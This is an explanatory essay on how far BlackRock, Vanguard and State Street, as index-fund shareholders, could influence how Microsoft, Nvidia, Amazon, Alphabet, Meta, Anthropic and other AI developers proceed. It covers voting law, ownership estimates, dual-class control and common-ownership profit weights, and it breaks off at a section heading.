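# Index-fund managers as a shareholder check on AI companies

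## What are index funds, and what can a shareholder make a company do?

An index fund is an investment fund that holds every share in a published list, such as the S&P 500, in fixed proportions instead of picking stocks. Three American asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, run most of the world's index funds, and scholars call them the Big Three. Because the lists include the big technology companies, the Big Three are among the largest outside shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Shareholders elect company boards, so the three managers could act as a check on how those companies develop artificial intelligence. How strong a check they are depends on what a shareholder's vote can do, which is mostly a matter of corporate law, and on whether the managers have any reason to use their votes.

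A share is a small piece of the ownership of a company. Its holder receives part of any profit the company pays out, can sell the share, and usually has one vote at the company's annual meeting. An investor can study companies and buy shares in the promising ones, or pay a fund manager to choose them. An index fund instead buys the companies on a list. The S&P 500, for example, lists about 500 large American companies and weights each by its market value, and a fund that tracks it buys all of them in those weights. Vanguard's published holdings list for its S&P 500 fund showed 503 stocks on July 31, 2026, with 7.55% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. A saver who put $100 into the fund that day therefore bought $7.55 of Nvidia, regardless of what the saver or anyone at Vanguard thought of the company.

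An index fund costs investors very little because it has no stock-pickers to pay. *Mirror Voting*, by the law professors Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026), estimates the cost at around three to five cents a year for each $100 invested.

### Who casts the votes

A saver who buys into the fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the Nvidia shares. The votes therefore belong to the fund, and in practice its manager controls them. In *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2022) explain that the manager usually recommends how to vote, the fund's directors or trustees approve, and the manager then casts the votes. Hu and colleagues put the number of people who do this for America's largest companies at about a dozen across the three firms, acting for millions of savers who never see a ballot. They also read the federal rule on voting by investment advisers, in force since 2003,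 as in effect requiring index funds to vote.

The manager still decides how to vote for most investors, but there are exceptions. A large pension fund that gives BlackRock a separate account to manage can keep its own votes. Since 2022 the managers have also offered voting choice, a programme that lets fund investors pick the policy the manager follows when voting their portion of a fund's shares. By mid-2022, clients with about a quarter of the eligible money had joined BlackRock's version, but much of the money was not eligible, and Bebchuk and Hirst calculate that those clients held 11% of BlackRock's index equity. Small savers have shown less interest. Vanguard had invited more than a million of them by the end of 2024, and about 40,000 had signed up.

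### Why three firms, and how large they have become

*The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), by the same two law professors, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, explains why so few firms dominate this business. One reason is economies of scale. In the paper's example, a $10 billion fund is a hundred times larger than a $100 million fund that tracks the same index, but it costs far less than a hundred times as much to run, so it can charge lower fees.

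Another reason applies to exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose units trade on a stock exchange all day. Anyone who buys an ETF pays slightly more than a seller receives at the same moment. That gap is narrower in big, busy funds, so they attract more money. A better product gives a newcomer little lasting advantage, because index funds are easy to copy and the Big Three can quickly offer something very similar. In 2019 the Big Three managed 45 of the 50 largest equity ETFs. Vanguard's S&P 500 ETF held $99 billion then, and in June 2026 it became the first ETF to pass $1 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *VOO Became the First ETF to Hit $1 Trillion*). Of the slightly more than $13 trillion in ETFs in late 2025, $11.8 trillion was in index funds (Tsekova and Hajric, 2025, *Quant who said passive era is 'worse than Marxism' doubles down*).

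Bebchuk and Hirst found that the Big Three's average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. Other investors' average stake fell from 86.5% in 2008 to 79.5% in 2017. Bebchuk and Hirst treated this as a decline of 0.84% a year and projected what would happen if it continued at that rate. To convert shares into votes, they assumed that the Big Three vote all their shares and that other investors vote 73% of theirs, the average for the previous decade.

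| Year | Big Three's share of S&P 500 stock | Big Three's share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (measured) | 20.5% | 25.4% |
| 2028 (projected) | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| 2038 (projected) | 33.4% | 40.8% |

The gap between the two columns comes mostly from individuals. About 71% of retail shareholders do not vote, compared with 9% of institutions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026).

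The projection now looks too high. In *Flows, Financing Decisions, and Institutional Ownership of the U.S. Equity Market*, Brav, Lund and Zhao (2026) found from the managers' regulatory filings that at the end of 2022 Vanguard held 8.84% of the S&P 500 by value, BlackRock 7.31% and State Street 4.38%. Their combined share was about 20.5%, up 2.2 percentage points from 18.3% in 2017 on the same measure. Bebchuk and Hirst's rate implies a rise of about 3.3 points over those five years. Only Vanguard has grown steadily. BlackRock's holdings jumped in 2009 because it bought a rival, Barclays Global Investors, and State Street's share of the whole market has hardly moved in a decade. Brav and colleagues add that a manager's share rises only while it attracts money faster than the market as a whole does, which gets harder as the manager gets bigger.

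The safest reading of the current figures is that the Big Three hold about a fifth of the shares and cast something like a quarter of the votes. Goswami's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (December 2025) gives roughly 20% of the US stock market, which is consistent with this. The say-on-pay review on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance gives 15 to 16% of the S&P 500, but in Bebchuk and Hirst's series the three had already passed that level by 2014. Hu and colleagues write that the three hold more than 25% of the shares of most S&P 500 firms, but they cite an older figure from Bebchuk and Hirst that measures votes.

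### What the law lets shareholders do

State law sets the rights of American shareholders, and most large companies are incorporated in Delaware. Shareholders there elect the directors, normally every year. A majority can also remove a director early, though usually only for cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders must approve a merger that would absorb their company and any change to its charter (its founding document), normally by a majority of all shares in existence. But the board has to propose either one first, so shareholders have only a veto.

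Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for disloyalty or for making no honest effort to oversee a serious risk. Courts will not second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with adequate information, so a shareholder who merely thinks an AI project is unwise will probably lose.

Shareholders cannot run the business. Delaware's statute places a company's affairs under the direction of its board, so even if 90% of the shares backed a resolution telling a company to stop training an AI model, the directors could lawfully continue. Shareholders can change the bylaws, the company's internal rules, without the board's approval, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2008 that bylaws may govern how a board reaches its decisions and may not dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw requiring the board to hear from a safety committee before approving a large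 training run might survive that test, but one banning the run almost certainly would not.

An ordinary investor who dislikes all this can sell, but an index fund can't. Its manager has promised savers the return of the whole index, and a fund that dropped Nvidia would no longer track the S&P 500. The Big Three also run funds whose managers are free to sell, but by Bebchuk and Hirst's count, index funds held 66% of BlackRock's assets, 74% of Vanguard's and 79% of State Street's in 2017.

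Scholars disagree about how being unable to sell a company's shares affects an index-fund manager's power over it. In *Hidden power of the Big Three*, Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo describe one camp that holds that such an owner has no threat to make, and another that holds that it has more reason to get the company changed. Both claims can be true, because a manager could easily have a strong motive to change a company but only its votes to act on it with.

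### One annual meeting, from proxy statement to result

Suppose that a Delaware company plans to train a very capable AI model, and some of its shareholders think the plan is reckless. Several weeks before the annual meeting, the company files a proxy statement, which lists every item up for a vote and the board's recommendation on each. In it, the company invites shareholders to vote by proxy, which means authorising someone at the meeting to cast their votes as instructed. Most of the ballot is routine. Director elections make up about 78% of management's items, and average support for management's items was 95.6% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). The ballot also has an advisory vote on executive pay and a vote on the auditor. This year it also includes a shareholder proposal that qualified under the federal rule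 on such proposals. In it, a shareholder requests that the board publish a report on the new model's risks.

During the weeks of persuasion that follow, two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, sell recommendations on how to vote. Each of the Big Three has a stewardship team that handles voting and talks with companies, and it applies the firm's written policy to the ballot. BlackRock's team is the largest in the industry, and Hu and colleagues put it at roughly 70 people for thousands of companies.

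A team worried about the model may ask to meet the directors. Private discussion between a shareholder and a company's directors or executives is called engagement. It has no legal force and produces no public vote count, and outsiders rarely learn what either side said. But it can cover details too specific for a ballot, such as who may halt a training run and on what evidence. Directors have a reason to listen because the team will soon be voting.

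Nearly all the votes are in by the day of the meeting. The meeting counts only if enough shares take part to make a quorum. In Delaware the default quorum is a majority of the shares, and a company's bylaws can lower it to a third. Hu and colleagues calculate that about one in ten meetings between 2005 and 2025 would have fallen short of a quorum if index funds had stayed away.

The same paper gives a worked example of how a block of index-fund votes can decide a director election. Shareholders cast 10 million votes, of which index funds cast 3 million, a little more than the Big Three's usual share. The other shareholders vote against the director by 4.2 million to 2.8 million, and the index funds vote in favour by 2.7 million to 0.3 million. The director wins with 55% of the vote, although 60% of the other shareholders' votes were against. If the index funds had split the other way, the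 director would have received 31%.

At many large companies, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the rest of the board decides whether to accept, so the director may stay. In a contested election, a dissident shareholder puts up rival candidates and those with the most votes take the seats, so incumbents can be removed outright. This is the closest shareholders come to forcing a change in company policy, and *Divergent Mandates* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the vote on directors an investor's most powerful tool for holding boards accountable. The Big Three seldom use that vote against incumbents. In the 2025 contests that Goswami reports on, Vanguard backed 8.6% of the dissident candidates, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%.

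If the ballot had included a merger, the vote would have been binding, and the deal would have failed without enough support. Merger approval legally depends on the fraction of all outstanding shares voted in favor, so not voting would have had the same effect as voting no.

The proposal for a risk report is only advisory, so the board may decline to write the report even if the proposal passes with 60% of the vote. Bebchuk and Hirst argue that such votes still influence executives, since directors want to keep broad support and avoid an open disagreement with a large group of owners. That seems right, but the pressure depends on directors believing that the same shareholders might vote against them next year, and the Big Three's record in contested elections gives them little reason to believe it.

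The company publishes the totals within four business days. Some months later, each fund files its own votes with the federal securities regulator, and anyone can then look up how Vanguard's S&P 500 fund voted on the risk report.

None of these powers lets the shareholders in this example control the AI model directly. They could ask the board for a report, press the directors in private, or elect a different board willing to delay the model, attach conditions to it or drop it. Could votes like these slow a risky AI project at a real company, attach conditions to it or stop it, and would the three firms that hold so many votes use them that way?

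## How much do the three largest index managers own, and where could their votes decide?

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together own roughly a fifth of each of Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon give every share one vote, so a fifth of the shares can decide a close vote. The founders of Alphabet and Meta, however, hold shares with ten votes each and can outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, plans to give outside shareholders almost no control.

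### The stakes at five companies

Two kinds of federal filing show who owns a company's shares. Form 13F is a quarterly list of the American shares that a large manager holds. An investor files Schedule 13G after passing 5% of a class of a company's voting shares, provided it is not trying to influence who controls the company. Companies copy the 13G figures, which can be old by then, into the ownership tables of their proxy statements. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's proxy statement (2026) both use figures that BlackRock reported in February 2024.

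Vanguard publishes better figures in its *Illustrative beneficial ownership information*, which lists its holdings in thousands of companies on December 31, 2025. It held 2.27 billion of Nvidia's 24.3 billion shares, or 9.3%. This matches the last 13G that Vanguard filed for the whole group, which PortfolioSavvy's *VANGUARD GROUP INC* summarises.

Data sites that compile the filings provide some of the missing figures for the other two managers. PortfolioSavvy's *Alphabet Inc* gives BlackRock's total holding in Alphabet, and Simply Wall St gives BlackRock's and State Street's stakes in Amazon. HoldingsIntel puts State Street's Meta shares at $50.6 billion and BlackRock's at $96.6 billion in early 2026.

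The cells marked "est." below are estimates based on the ratios between the managers' holdings. BlackRock holds 85 to 89% as many shares as Vanguard in Alphabet and Amazon, and State Street holds a little over half as many as BlackRock in Amazon and Meta. Index funds hold most of these shares, so the ratios should be similar at the other companies.

| | Vanguard (Dec 2025) | BlackRock | State Street | Together |
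|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, shares and votes | 9.7% | 8% (est.) | 4% (est.) | about 22% |
| Nvidia, shares and votes | 9.3% | 8% (est.) | 4% (est.) | about 21% |
| Amazon, shares and votes | 7.8% | 6.9% (2026) | 3.7% (2026) | about 18% |
| Alphabet, shares | 7.8% | 6.6% (Dec 2025) | 3.5% (est.) | about 18% |
| Alphabet, votes | 3.7% | 2.5% (Feb 2024) | 1.3% (est.) | about 7.5% |
| Meta, shares | 7.9% | 6.2% (Feb 2024) | 3.3% (est.) | about 17% |
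| Meta, votes | 3.6% | 2.8% (Feb 2024) | 1.5% (est.) | about 8% |

The three managers own smaller percentages of Amazon and Meta than of Microsoft and Nvidia because the main indexes count only the shares that the public can buy. Jeff Bezos still owns about 8% of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg 13% of Meta, and index funds buy in proportion to the remaining shares.

Nonvoting stock is a second cause of the gap between shares and votes at Alphabet. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Class C makes up 45% of all Alphabet shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) by the data vendor sec-api.io. The S&P 500 includes both Class A and Class C, so a fund that tracks it has to buy both. At the end of 2025, 421 million of the 950 million Alphabet shares in Vanguard's list, or 44%, were Class C.

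BlackRock can't vote every share in its column either. It reported sole voting power over about 90% of its Class A shares at both Alphabet and Meta, presumably because some clients keep their votes.

Vanguard's shares in the five companies were worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, adding the Alphabet total to the other four values in Equibles' *VANGUARD GROUP INC*. That was 21% of the $6.6 trillion in American-listed shares that Vanguard held for its clients, according to its 13F. All five companies are spending heavily on AI or selling the chips for it.

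### Why Vanguard's total is now harder to read

On January 12, 2026, Vanguard moved the management of its U.S. funds into two wholly owned advisers, Vanguard Capital Management and Vanguard Portfolio Management. Each has its own investment managers and a stewardship team that handles voting for its funds. Vanguard published its illustrative list to show how the holdings would have been divided between the two advisers if the change had happened two weeks earlier.

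| Share of voting stock (Class A only at Alphabet and Meta) | Vanguard Capital Management | Vanguard Portfolio Management |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Nvidia | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Alphabet | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Meta | 7.4% | 1.7% |

Securities rules normally attribute a subsidiary's shares to its parent, but parts of a group can report separately if they invest and vote independently. In March 2026 the parent company, Vanguard, therefore reported that it no longer beneficially owned any Alphabet or Meta shares. Beneficial ownership here means power over the voting or sale of a share, regardless of who gets the profit. Neither of Vanguard's advisers had filed its own report on Meta by the time Meta published its proxy statement in April. The proxy statement's ownership table lists BlackRock and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, as the only outside holders above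 5%. Vanguard, which had more shares than either, appears in a footnote.

Vanguard Capital Management is above the 5% threshold at all five companies and should return to the tables in next year's proxy statements. Vanguard Portfolio Management is far below the threshold at all five, so readers will probably see only one of the two Vanguard advisers.

An older Simply Wall St page lists The Vanguard Group with 7.93% of Alphabet, while a newer one, *Alphabet Ownership*, lists the adviser Vanguard Capital Management with 5.56%. Comparing the two could give the false impression that Vanguard had sold about 30% of its stake. Sources also disagree about Vanguard Capital Management's stake in Amazon. Boardroom Alpha gives 5.9%, Simply Wall St gives 6.4%, and Vanguard's own list implies 6.7%.

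Westcott (2026) reports in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview* that the other two managers have also divided their stewardship teams. BlackRock's second team covers its actively managed funds, so the original team still casts the index funds' votes. Westcott expects that the teams within each firm may vote differently over time, and that voting choice will split the votes further.

For AI companies the effect looks modest so far, because Vanguard Capital Management has between 77% and 85% of Vanguard's shares in each of the five, so its team matters much more than Vanguard's other team. But if the two teams disagreed, their votes would partly cancel out. If the larger team voted its 7.2% of Nvidia for a proposal and the smaller team voted its 2.1% against, Vanguard's net contribution would be about 5% of the shares instead of 9.3%. Campaigners also now have to persuade at least five or six stewardship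 teams, up from three.

### What a fifth of the shares can decide

Suppose the Big Three own 20 of a company's 100 shares, each share has one vote, and 80 shares are voted, including all of theirs. The Big Three then cast 25% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than 40 votes for a majority. If the Big Three support it, it needs more than 20 of the other 60 votes, or just over one third. If they oppose it, it needs more than 40 of those 60, or just over two thirds.

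More generally, if a group casts a fraction *b* of the votes, all for one side, that side needs a fraction (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the other votes to reach half. The Big Three hold 22% of Microsoft's shares. At the same turnout, they would cast 27.5% of the votes, and their side would need 31% of the others.

An 80% turnout is realistic. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that owners of 80% of its ordinary Class A shares were present or represented at the May meeting. But turnout is lower on most items, because brokers who receive no instructions from a client may vote that client's shares only on routine business such as choosing the auditor. On other items these shares count as "broker non-votes", and Meta had 213 million of them. Without them, Class A turnout on the shareholder proposals was about 70%. At that level, a 20% holding becomes 29% of the votes cast, and the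 Big Three would need only 30% of the other votes for a majority.

The textbook figure of one third is therefore, if anything, a little high for the kind of proposal AI campaigners bring. The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that three competing firms, with five or more teams among them, all vote the same way. At 80% turnout, Vanguard alone would cast under 12% of the votes at Nvidia, and a proposal backed by Vanguard but not the other two would need 43% of all other votes cast to pass.

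Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has a large but not dominant stake in the company. Amazon has one class of stock with one vote per share, according to Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises technology shareholders. Bezos is the largest individual owner, with $255 billion of stock in mid-May 2026, according to the Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?*. BlackRock had $197 billion, Vanguard Capital Management $169 billion and State Street $104 billion. Together those three holdings were nearly twice the size of his, even without counting the shares held by Vanguard's second adviser.

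At 80% turnout, Bezos would cast about 10% of Amazon's votes and the Big Three about 23%. If he opposed a proposal that they supported, they could win with 40% of the remaining votes.

The Big Three's support would not currently be enough to pass an AI proposal, because other shareholders have shown little interest. The best-supported AI-related proposal at Amazon in 2026 received 18.4%, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Even if all the Big Three had voted against it and then switched sides, support would have risen by about 23 points, to roughly 41%.

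Outside shareholders sometimes defeat the board at these companies. At Nvidia's June 2026 meeting, they approved a non-binding proposal to replace the company's supermajority voting requirements with a simple majority, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. The board had recommended a vote against it, as Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Proxy filing summary* (2026) notes. The proposal concerned a long-standing corporate governance issue unrelated to AI, but the result shows that a majority can vote against the board's advice at the company that sells most of the industry's advanced chips.

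Supermajority rules also make it easier for a block of 20% to defeat a change. If a company requires approval from two thirds of all its shares and only 80% of the shares vote, the Big Three can defeat a change by themselves because the other voters hold only 60%. Under a simple majority of votes cast, they need allies to defeat anything. The reform that Nvidia's shareholders endorsed would therefore make changes easier to pass and weaken the managers' power to veto them.

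The Big Three's influence at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could extend to AI developers whose shares they can't vote. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon is one in Anthropic. Both also rent computing power to AI developers, much of it running on Nvidia's chips. The board of any of these companies could affect developers by attaching safety conditions to the company's investments or computing contracts.

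### Why no outside vote can win at Meta or Alphabet

Shares with ten votes each let someone control a company while owning a small part of it. If all of a founder's shares have ten votes and everyone else's have one, the founder has a majority of the votes with just over one eleventh, or about 9.1%, of the voting shares. This is the point at which 10*f* exceeds 1 − *f*, where *f* is the founder's fraction of those shares.

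Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares and had 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026. At Alphabet, Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% on April 6, for a total of 52.7%, though Glass Lewis gives 52.9%. Alphabet pays its employees in nonvoting Class C shares, so each year's new stock dilutes the founders' share of the profits but not their share of the votes.

The founders' share of the votes counted is larger than those percentages, because they always vote and many other shareholders don't. Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes were 69% of those counted on Meta's shareholder proposals in May, so a proposal backed by every other participating shareholder would have received 31%. The equivalent maximum at Alphabet in June was about 40%.

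Both meetings included a proposal to end this arrangement. The Meta proposal, published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the board to phase in one vote per share over seven years or another period it can justify. PRI is an investor network that grew out of the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* has almost the same text and notes that Page and Brin own less than 11% of the company. Support was 26.5% at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet, which is very high given the ceilings of 31% and 40%.

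Neither company publishes results by class of share, but subtracting the founders' votes gives an estimate of how the other shareholders voted. This assumes that the founders voted all their shares, that they voted all of them against, and that abstentions and broker non-votes can be left out.

| | Meta, May 2026 | Alphabet, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for equal voting | 1.313 billion | 3.847 billion |
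| Votes against | 3.648 billion | 8.503 billion |
| Founders' votes | 3.419 billion | 7.480 billion |
| Votes against, without founders | 0.229 billion | 1.023 billion |
| Official support | 26.5% | 31.2% |
| Estimated support without founders | 85% | 79% |

The Meta estimate is solid. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reaches the same 85% with the same method, and the proposal's sponsors put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's report shows that practically every ten-vote share was represented, and Zuckerberg can't have voted his whole block in favour, since the proposal received fewer than half as many votes as he has.

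Alphabet's figure is less certain, because people other than Page and Brin own about 88 million of the ten-vote shares. The table's 79% counts these owners as outsiders. The sec-api.io analysis assumes that they all voted with the board and excludes them along with the founders. It estimates support among ordinary Class A holders at 96%, but that estimate depends on the assumption. Either way, a large majority of non-founders wanted equal votes.

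The choice of method matters more when a vote is closer. By the same analysis, outsiders rejected Alphabet's executive pay, with 41% in favour. Excluding only the two founders' votes puts support at about 52%, a narrow approval.

Based on the holdings above, the Big Three could vote about 430 million Meta shares (200 million at Vanguard, 143 million at BlackRock and perhaps 83 million at State Street). But only 229 million non-founder votes were cast against equal voting, and another 8 million abstained. If the managers voted all their shares, at least two fifths of their votes must have been in favour. At Alphabet, the same calculation doesn't show how they voted, because there were enough votes against to include nearly all of theirs.

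Zuckerberg's shares can also decide director elections at Meta. John Elkann won his board seat with 82.7% of the vote, but corpgov calculates that he would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares. At a company where all shares carry equal votes, he would normally have had to at least offer his resignation after that result.

A shareholder vote at Alphabet or Meta can still embarrass the board, and the index managers can still ask for meetings. But the directors know that the founders alone decide whether they keep their seats. Unless the founders agree to reform, they can lose that control only by selling shares, because a ten-vote share normally becomes a one-vote share when an outsider buys it. Page and Brin would drop to half of all votes if they sold about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares, less than a tenth. Zuckerberg would have to sell about a third of his. Even then,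 the founders would keep winning most ballots for a while, because many of the shareholders who oppose them don't vote.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. *Fortune* described the planned structure that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

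If the Big Three came to own 20% of Anthropic's other shares, and those shares had equal votes, the managers would have 20% of the remaining 49.9% of votes, or about 10% of the total. They could not win a vote even if every other public shareholder joined them, and they could not replace the directors the trust elects, who are a majority of the board.

Anthropic's founders are also less likely to lose control than Zuckerberg or Page and Brin. Control at Meta and Alphabet shrinks as the founders sell stock, but Anthropic's single share keeps 50.1% of the vote however little stock its founders own. Each of them has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any control. Their control ends only after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment can change it.

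Anthropic's structure may or may not be bad for safety. A trust without a financial stake might slow a dangerous project that profit-minded shareholders would want to hurry, and the structure protects it from their pressure. But it protects the trust equally from shareholders who think the company is being reckless. Index managers can therefore do almost nothing to check Anthropic, and its safety depends on the trustees and seven founders.

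OpenAI has a different barrier. When it restructured in October 2025, it announced that its nonprofit foundation would appoint the new company's directors and hold about 26% of the company. Microsoft would hold about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Funding rounds since then will have reduced the foundation's and Microsoft's stakes.

The Big Three have an indirect interest in about 6% of OpenAI's value on the 2025 figures, because they hold 22% of Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI. But Microsoft's management decides how to use Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, so the index managers can influence it only through Microsoft's board, which does not appoint OpenAI's board.

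xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. A shareholder with concerns about xAI's models therefore has to raise them with SpaceX, where Musk has control. Index funds that own SpaceX shares are in much the same position as they are at Meta, with the added difficulty that the AI business is one part of a larger company.

### How index rules could bring in the labs without the votes

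Index providers set the rules that determine whether a newly listed AI lab joins an index. If it does, funds that track the index have to buy its shares. The Big Three could therefore become some of the largest outside owners of Anthropic, or of OpenAI if it lists, with almost no say in either company.

Index firms have tried to discourage unequal voting rights through their admission rules. In 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices, which keeps the S&P 500, stopped admitting companies with more than one class of shares, but it dropped the rule in 2023. FTSE Russell, another index firm, chose a milder test in 2017, requiring public investors to hold more than 5% of a company's votes. If a lab with Anthropic's structure sold a tenth of its ordinary shares to the public, those investors would hold 10% of 49.9% of the votes, or 4.99%, so the lab would need to sell slightly more to pass the test.

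How soon index funds buy shares in a newly listed AI lab depends on the index they track. The S&P 500 has traditionally required a year of trading and a record of profit, which could keep out a lab that loses money because of its computing costs. Some broader indexes add very large new listings within days or weeks, and the Big Three run large funds that track those indexes.

The Big Three's stakes would start small and grow. Consider a lab worth $1 trillion that sells 10% of its ordinary shares in its first offering, and whose founders keep a special share with 50.1% of the votes. Most indexes weight companies by the shares the public can trade, so index funds would at first base their purchases on the $100 billion of stock sold in the offering. If the Big Three held a fifth of that stock, they would own $20 billion, or 2% of the company, and have about 1% of the votes.

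Over the next few years, employees and early investors sell their shares. Once the public holds 80% of the ordinary shares, the Big Three's fifth of those would be 16% of the company, worth $160 billion at the same price, with about 8% of the votes. Index rules would have required their funds to put another $140 billion into the lab, and the founders would still win every ballot that their special share covers.

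## Would owning every competitor make a shareholder want a slower AI race?

When an AI company delays a model to test it, some of its customers go to a rival. A shareholder who owns only the first company loses that business, but one who owns the same fraction of both companies gets part of it back through the rival's profits, so the delay costs them less. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies, and they have a formula for how much it should change a company's decisions. With the Big Three's current stakes, the formula implies a large effect at Microsoft and Amazon and very little at Meta. But the theory concerns profit, and an investor who owns the whole industry has some financial reasons to want caution and others to want more AI sooner.

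### Where the theory comes from

Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, argued that when trading shares is cheap, investors spread their money over many companies, so the shareholders of one company also own shares in its competitors. These diversified shareholders may not want managers to maximise their own company's profit, although textbooks assume that managers do this because shareholders want it. If an airline earns $1 million from a price cut that costs another airline $1.5 million, people who own equal fractions of both are worse off. Rotemberg concluded that managers who serve such shareholders will compete less. If every investor held every company in the same proportions, the industry would behave like a monopoly.

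This doesn't require a conspiracy, because company managers only need to know roughly who their shareholders are and act in their interest. The economist Martin Schmalz (2019) stresses that the main concern in this literature is not that asset managers carry information between competitors or arrange collusion, although no evidence rules that out.

In 1986 Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop developed a way to measure the effect on competition when rival companies own a joint venture. Daniel O'Brien and Salop extended the method to other kinds of partial ownership in 2000. They separated two things that normally come together in a share: a claim on profit, which gives an investor a reason to care what a company does, and control, which gives the company's managers a reason to care what the investor wants. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share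 of the stock, so other shareholders have much less control than their claim on profit would suggest.

### How much one company should care about another's profit

Call the company *j* and its rival *k*. An investor *i* owns a fraction β(ij) of company *j* and a fraction β(ik) of company *k*. If the companies earn profits π(j) and π(k), the investor's income from the two is

β(ij) π(j) + β(ik) π(k).

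Company *j*'s managers have many investors to please, so they give each investor's income a weight, γ(ij), which measures that investor's influence over them. A common assumption, called proportional control, sets this weight equal to the investor's share of the votes. The managers then maximise the weighted sum over all investors:

Σ γ(ij) [β(ij) π(j) + β(ik) π(k)].

In this sum, π(j) is multiplied by Σ γ(ij) β(ij). Dividing everything by that number doesn't change which decision is best, and it leaves

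π(j) + κ π(k), where κ = Σ γ(ij) β(ik) / Σ γ(ij) β(ij).

The profit weight κ (kappa) is how much company *j*'s managers value a dollar of the rival's profit relative to a dollar of their own company's. If κ is 0, they ignore the rival's profit, as textbook models assume. If κ is 1, they act as if the two companies had merged.

κ depends heavily on votes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three index managers own 8%, 7% and 4% of each of two AI companies. Every share has one vote, and a million people own the other 81% of each company in equal amounts. The top of the fraction is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0129. The bottom is the same, because the managers own the same fractions of both companies, so κ is 1. The million small shareholders hardly affect the result because the formula multiplies each investor's votes by that investor's stake, and together they add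 less than 0.000001 to either sum.

Suppose the first company now has a founder with 13% of its equity and 60% of its votes. Some early employees also have high-vote shares, so the three managers have about 3%, 2.6% and 1.5% of the votes. The top of the fraction falls to 0.03 × 0.08 + 0.026 × 0.07 + 0.015 × 0.04, or 0.0048. The founder owns none of the rival, so the founder's stake adds nothing to the top, but it adds 0.60 × 0.13, or 0.078, to the bottom. The profit weight is now 0.0048 / 0.0828, or about 0.06.

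Suppose the first company could delay a model for more safety tests, which would cost it 10 and gain its rival 7. Its managers would see a net cost of 10 − 7κ, which is 3 without the founder and 9.6 with him or her. The index managers' financial interest and the loss to their funds are the same in both cases, but the company's managers need to care less about that interest when there is a founder.

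The rival has no founder, so the weight it puts on the first company's profit is still 1. Unequal weights like these are normal. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), which applies the same formula to the lithium industry, notes that two companies can put different weights on each other's profit and that a weight can exceed 1. A weight exceeds 1 when a company's influential shareholders own more of the other company than of the one they influence.

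The stakes estimated earlier for the real companies give similar results. If we count only the Big Three and the founders, and assume proportional control, Microsoft would value a dollar of Meta's profit at about 80 cents, and Meta would value a dollar of Microsoft's at about 8 cents. Amazon, where Jeff Bezos holds 8%, would value a dollar of Microsoft's profit at about 78 cents.

These figures can overstate the managers' influence. If the three managers in the example owned 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.4% of each company, κ would still be about 1, because every other shareholder would still own much less. A board seems unlikely to run its company for the benefit of investors who together hold less than 2% of the votes.

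The formula also gives odd results when someone has many votes but little stock. If the founder sold down to 1% of the equity but kept 60% of the votes, κ would rise from 0.06 to about 0.45, even though the index managers would gain no votes. A trust that controls a company but owns no stock, such as the one that will elect most of Anthropic's board, would drop out of the formula because its stake is zero. Applied mechanically, the formula would then treat the company as if its other shareholders ran it.

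O'Brien himself, writing in Competition Policy International (2019), calls knowledge of how ownership turns into control "unsettled" and warns that many people have misunderstood the empirical findings. Testing whether common ownership changes real companies' behaviour requires data. The formula is better at showing what shareholders' interests favour, and that a founder's votes can make those interests almost irrelevant.

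### When would a common owner accept a safety delay?

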